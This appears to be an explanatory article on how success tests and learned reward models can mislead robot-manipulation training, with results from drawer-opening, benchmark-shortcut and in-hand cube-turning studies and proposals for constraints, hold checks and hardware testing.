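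Tracking the success rate during training doesn't always reveal that a reward model is rewarding failed attempts. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the learned reward model Robometer as the judge. True success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points.

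This happens because a behaviour only has to score better than the one it replaces to become more common. If training also penalises departures from the initial policy, the ideal policy gives each outcome its initial probability multiplied by e^(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here R is the outcome's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy started with about 17% successes and 14% wrong drawers. Suppose the judge gives both a score of 0.8 and every other failure 0.2. With β = 0.5, successes rise to 33% and wrong drawers to 27%, while other failures become less common.

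Training on the simulator's own success test raised success by 13.9 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence for training on r where the simulator can compute it accurately. The learned judge also improved when Luo and colleagues redrew each video so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its starting place, because an attempt that opened the wrong drawer then showed no progress.

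### How much does a high success rate prove?

A correct success test can still support less than people read into it. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined five popular benchmarks. They took the success tests as given and asked whether a high score is evidence of general ability. They identify four ways in which it may not be:

- *Shortcut solvability*: a policy can score well without the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
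- *Lack of statistical significance*: the gap between two policies may be too small to rule out chance.
- *Creeping overfitting*: over time, policies become tuned to the benchmark's narrow test conditions.
- *Data-source dependence*: a high score may come from training on data very close to the test.

One test for shortcuts used a deliberately small model with 90 million parameters, made up of an image encoder and a simple network that chooses actions. On most of the benchmarks, the model could not read instructions and received only a learned code for each task, so it could memorise what to do for each code without understanding the task description.

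| Benchmark | Small model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four sets of tasks | 92.4% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |
| CALVIN, tasks completed out of five | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% |

On three of the four LIBERO sets, the small model came within one percentage point of the best published result. Jiang and colleagues chose its best checkpoint using the test tasks, which the benchmark allows. The last checkpoint averaged 95.1% on LIBERO, compared with 97.6% for the best one, so the shortcut doesn't depend on that choice. They conclude only that a high LIBERO score isn't enough to show general ability, though a policy with that score may still have it.

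Only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv could be shown to be statistically significant, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but a stronger test would require each policy's result on each attempt, which published averages don't show.

CALVIN's usual test always starts the blocks in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the range used in training, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. On SimplerEnv, small policies trained on scripted demonstrations recorded right beside the test positions succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. The reported result for a much larger model with broad training was 92.

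Cube-turning benchmarks are less prone to some of these problems because they draw targets from all possible orientations. But if a policy is trained and tested on one cube in one simulator, its success shows only that it can turn that cube under that simulator's physics.

### What only the shaped reward records

Success tests also leave out things that users care about. A hand that squeezes an object with 3 newtons gets the same r as one that squeezes it with 30 if both reach the target. If the harder grip raised success from 90% to 91%, training on r alone would favour it, even if it sometimes cracked the object. Shaped rewards often penalise large or jerky movements, which at least discourages such behaviour.

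In the drawer experiment, when Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's success test, the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer, with or without the right one, rose by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.6). Failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer barely increased, so most of the rise came from attempts that opened both drawers. The test counts those attempts as full successes, although the cabinet's owner might not want the wrong drawer opened.

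A human judge can miss such problems too. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on large torques from their simulated tasks because a person watching a video can't see torque. Human comparisons could therefore teach a robot to move in a way that looks right, but not to limit the strain on its motors. Petrenko and colleagues warned that their high-scoring simulated policies could damage real robot arms.

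This doesn't make h the right objective, because its weights are usually chosen to help training and its terms serve different purposes. The distance from the fingers to a handle is only a guide and would stop mattering once the hand could open the door, but people would still care about force and drops even if the hand always succeeded. Keeping all of h would not be enough to protect the object, however, because MotrixLab's cube task sets its drop penalty to zero.

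A clearer approach is to keep the wanted terms out of the reward and set limits on them:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here C is a cost, such as the expected number of drops per episode, and d is the most the user will accept. Training can handle the limit with a multiplier, as HEPO does, although HEPO's constraint sets a minimum for success rather than a maximum for harm. The designer has to choose d, which is easier to discuss with a user than a penalty weight of 0.0002.

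A limit on average force still allows occasional high forces. If the cost C is the average peak force and the limit is 5 newtons, a policy can use 4 newtons in 95 of every 100 episodes and 24 newtons in the other five. Limiting the share of episodes that go above 10 newtons would rule this out. Both limits depend on the simulator's estimate of force, which may be badly wrong in cases like the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues found.

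### Which remedies catch which errors?

The easiest remedy is to require the robot to hold the goal state. Song and colleagues' repaired tests count a success only after the conditions have held for one second, and scripted experts still passed them in 1,233 episodes. A hold rules out toppling stacks and objects that fly through the target. It wouldn't catch a gripper that hovers above a bell or hides an object from the camera, because the gripper can stay in either position indefinitely. If training also uses the hold, the policy and value function should receive a timer as part of the state, because otherwise two states that look identical can earn different rewards.

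*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, argues that a single success-or-failure label is insufficient because behaviour also differs in progress, safety and quality. For a hand, a useful report might give the success rate alongside the drop rate and the share of successes that exceeded a force limit. These figures reveal a trade-off, but someone still has to decide whether two extra successes are worth one extra drop. Setting a limit on drops means making that decision before training begins.

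Wan and colleagues find that judgements of a policy's attempts tend to become less informative about the task as they become easier to make and more frequent. It therefore makes sense to train with a test that takes little effort to run, then check a sample of the final policy's attempts with a more laborious one, such as having a person review several camera views and a force reading.

Testing a policy under changed conditions shows whether its success depends on details of the benchmark. For a cube-turning policy, this could mean changing the friction, using a heavier cube or switching to a different physics engine. Switching engines would also help expose simulator faults that the two engines don't share.

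Testing on hardware is the most demanding check, because it exposes errors that h and r do not detect in simulation. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), for example, a policy trained in simulation turned a simulated block to a median of 50 targets in a row, the maximum possible. On a real Shadow Hand, with cameras tracking markers on the hand and block, the median was 13. Another policy, trained without random variation in the simulator's physics and measurements, had a median of zero on the real hand.

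More recent evidence comes from arms with grippers. Luo and colleagues ran their drawer policies on a real arm in 2026, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the learned judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's success test | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the learned judge with redrawn videos | 18.3% | 10.8% |

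The success rates of the three trained policies are too close to tell apart with this many trials. The wrong-drawer rates do differ, so a fault in the simulated reward carried over to the real robot, and the success rates alone would not have shown it.

Trials on real hardware still need a definition of success. OpenAI's count of targets reached would be the same for a gentle hand and one that wore out its tendons. If users care about force and wear, a hardware test has to measure them too.
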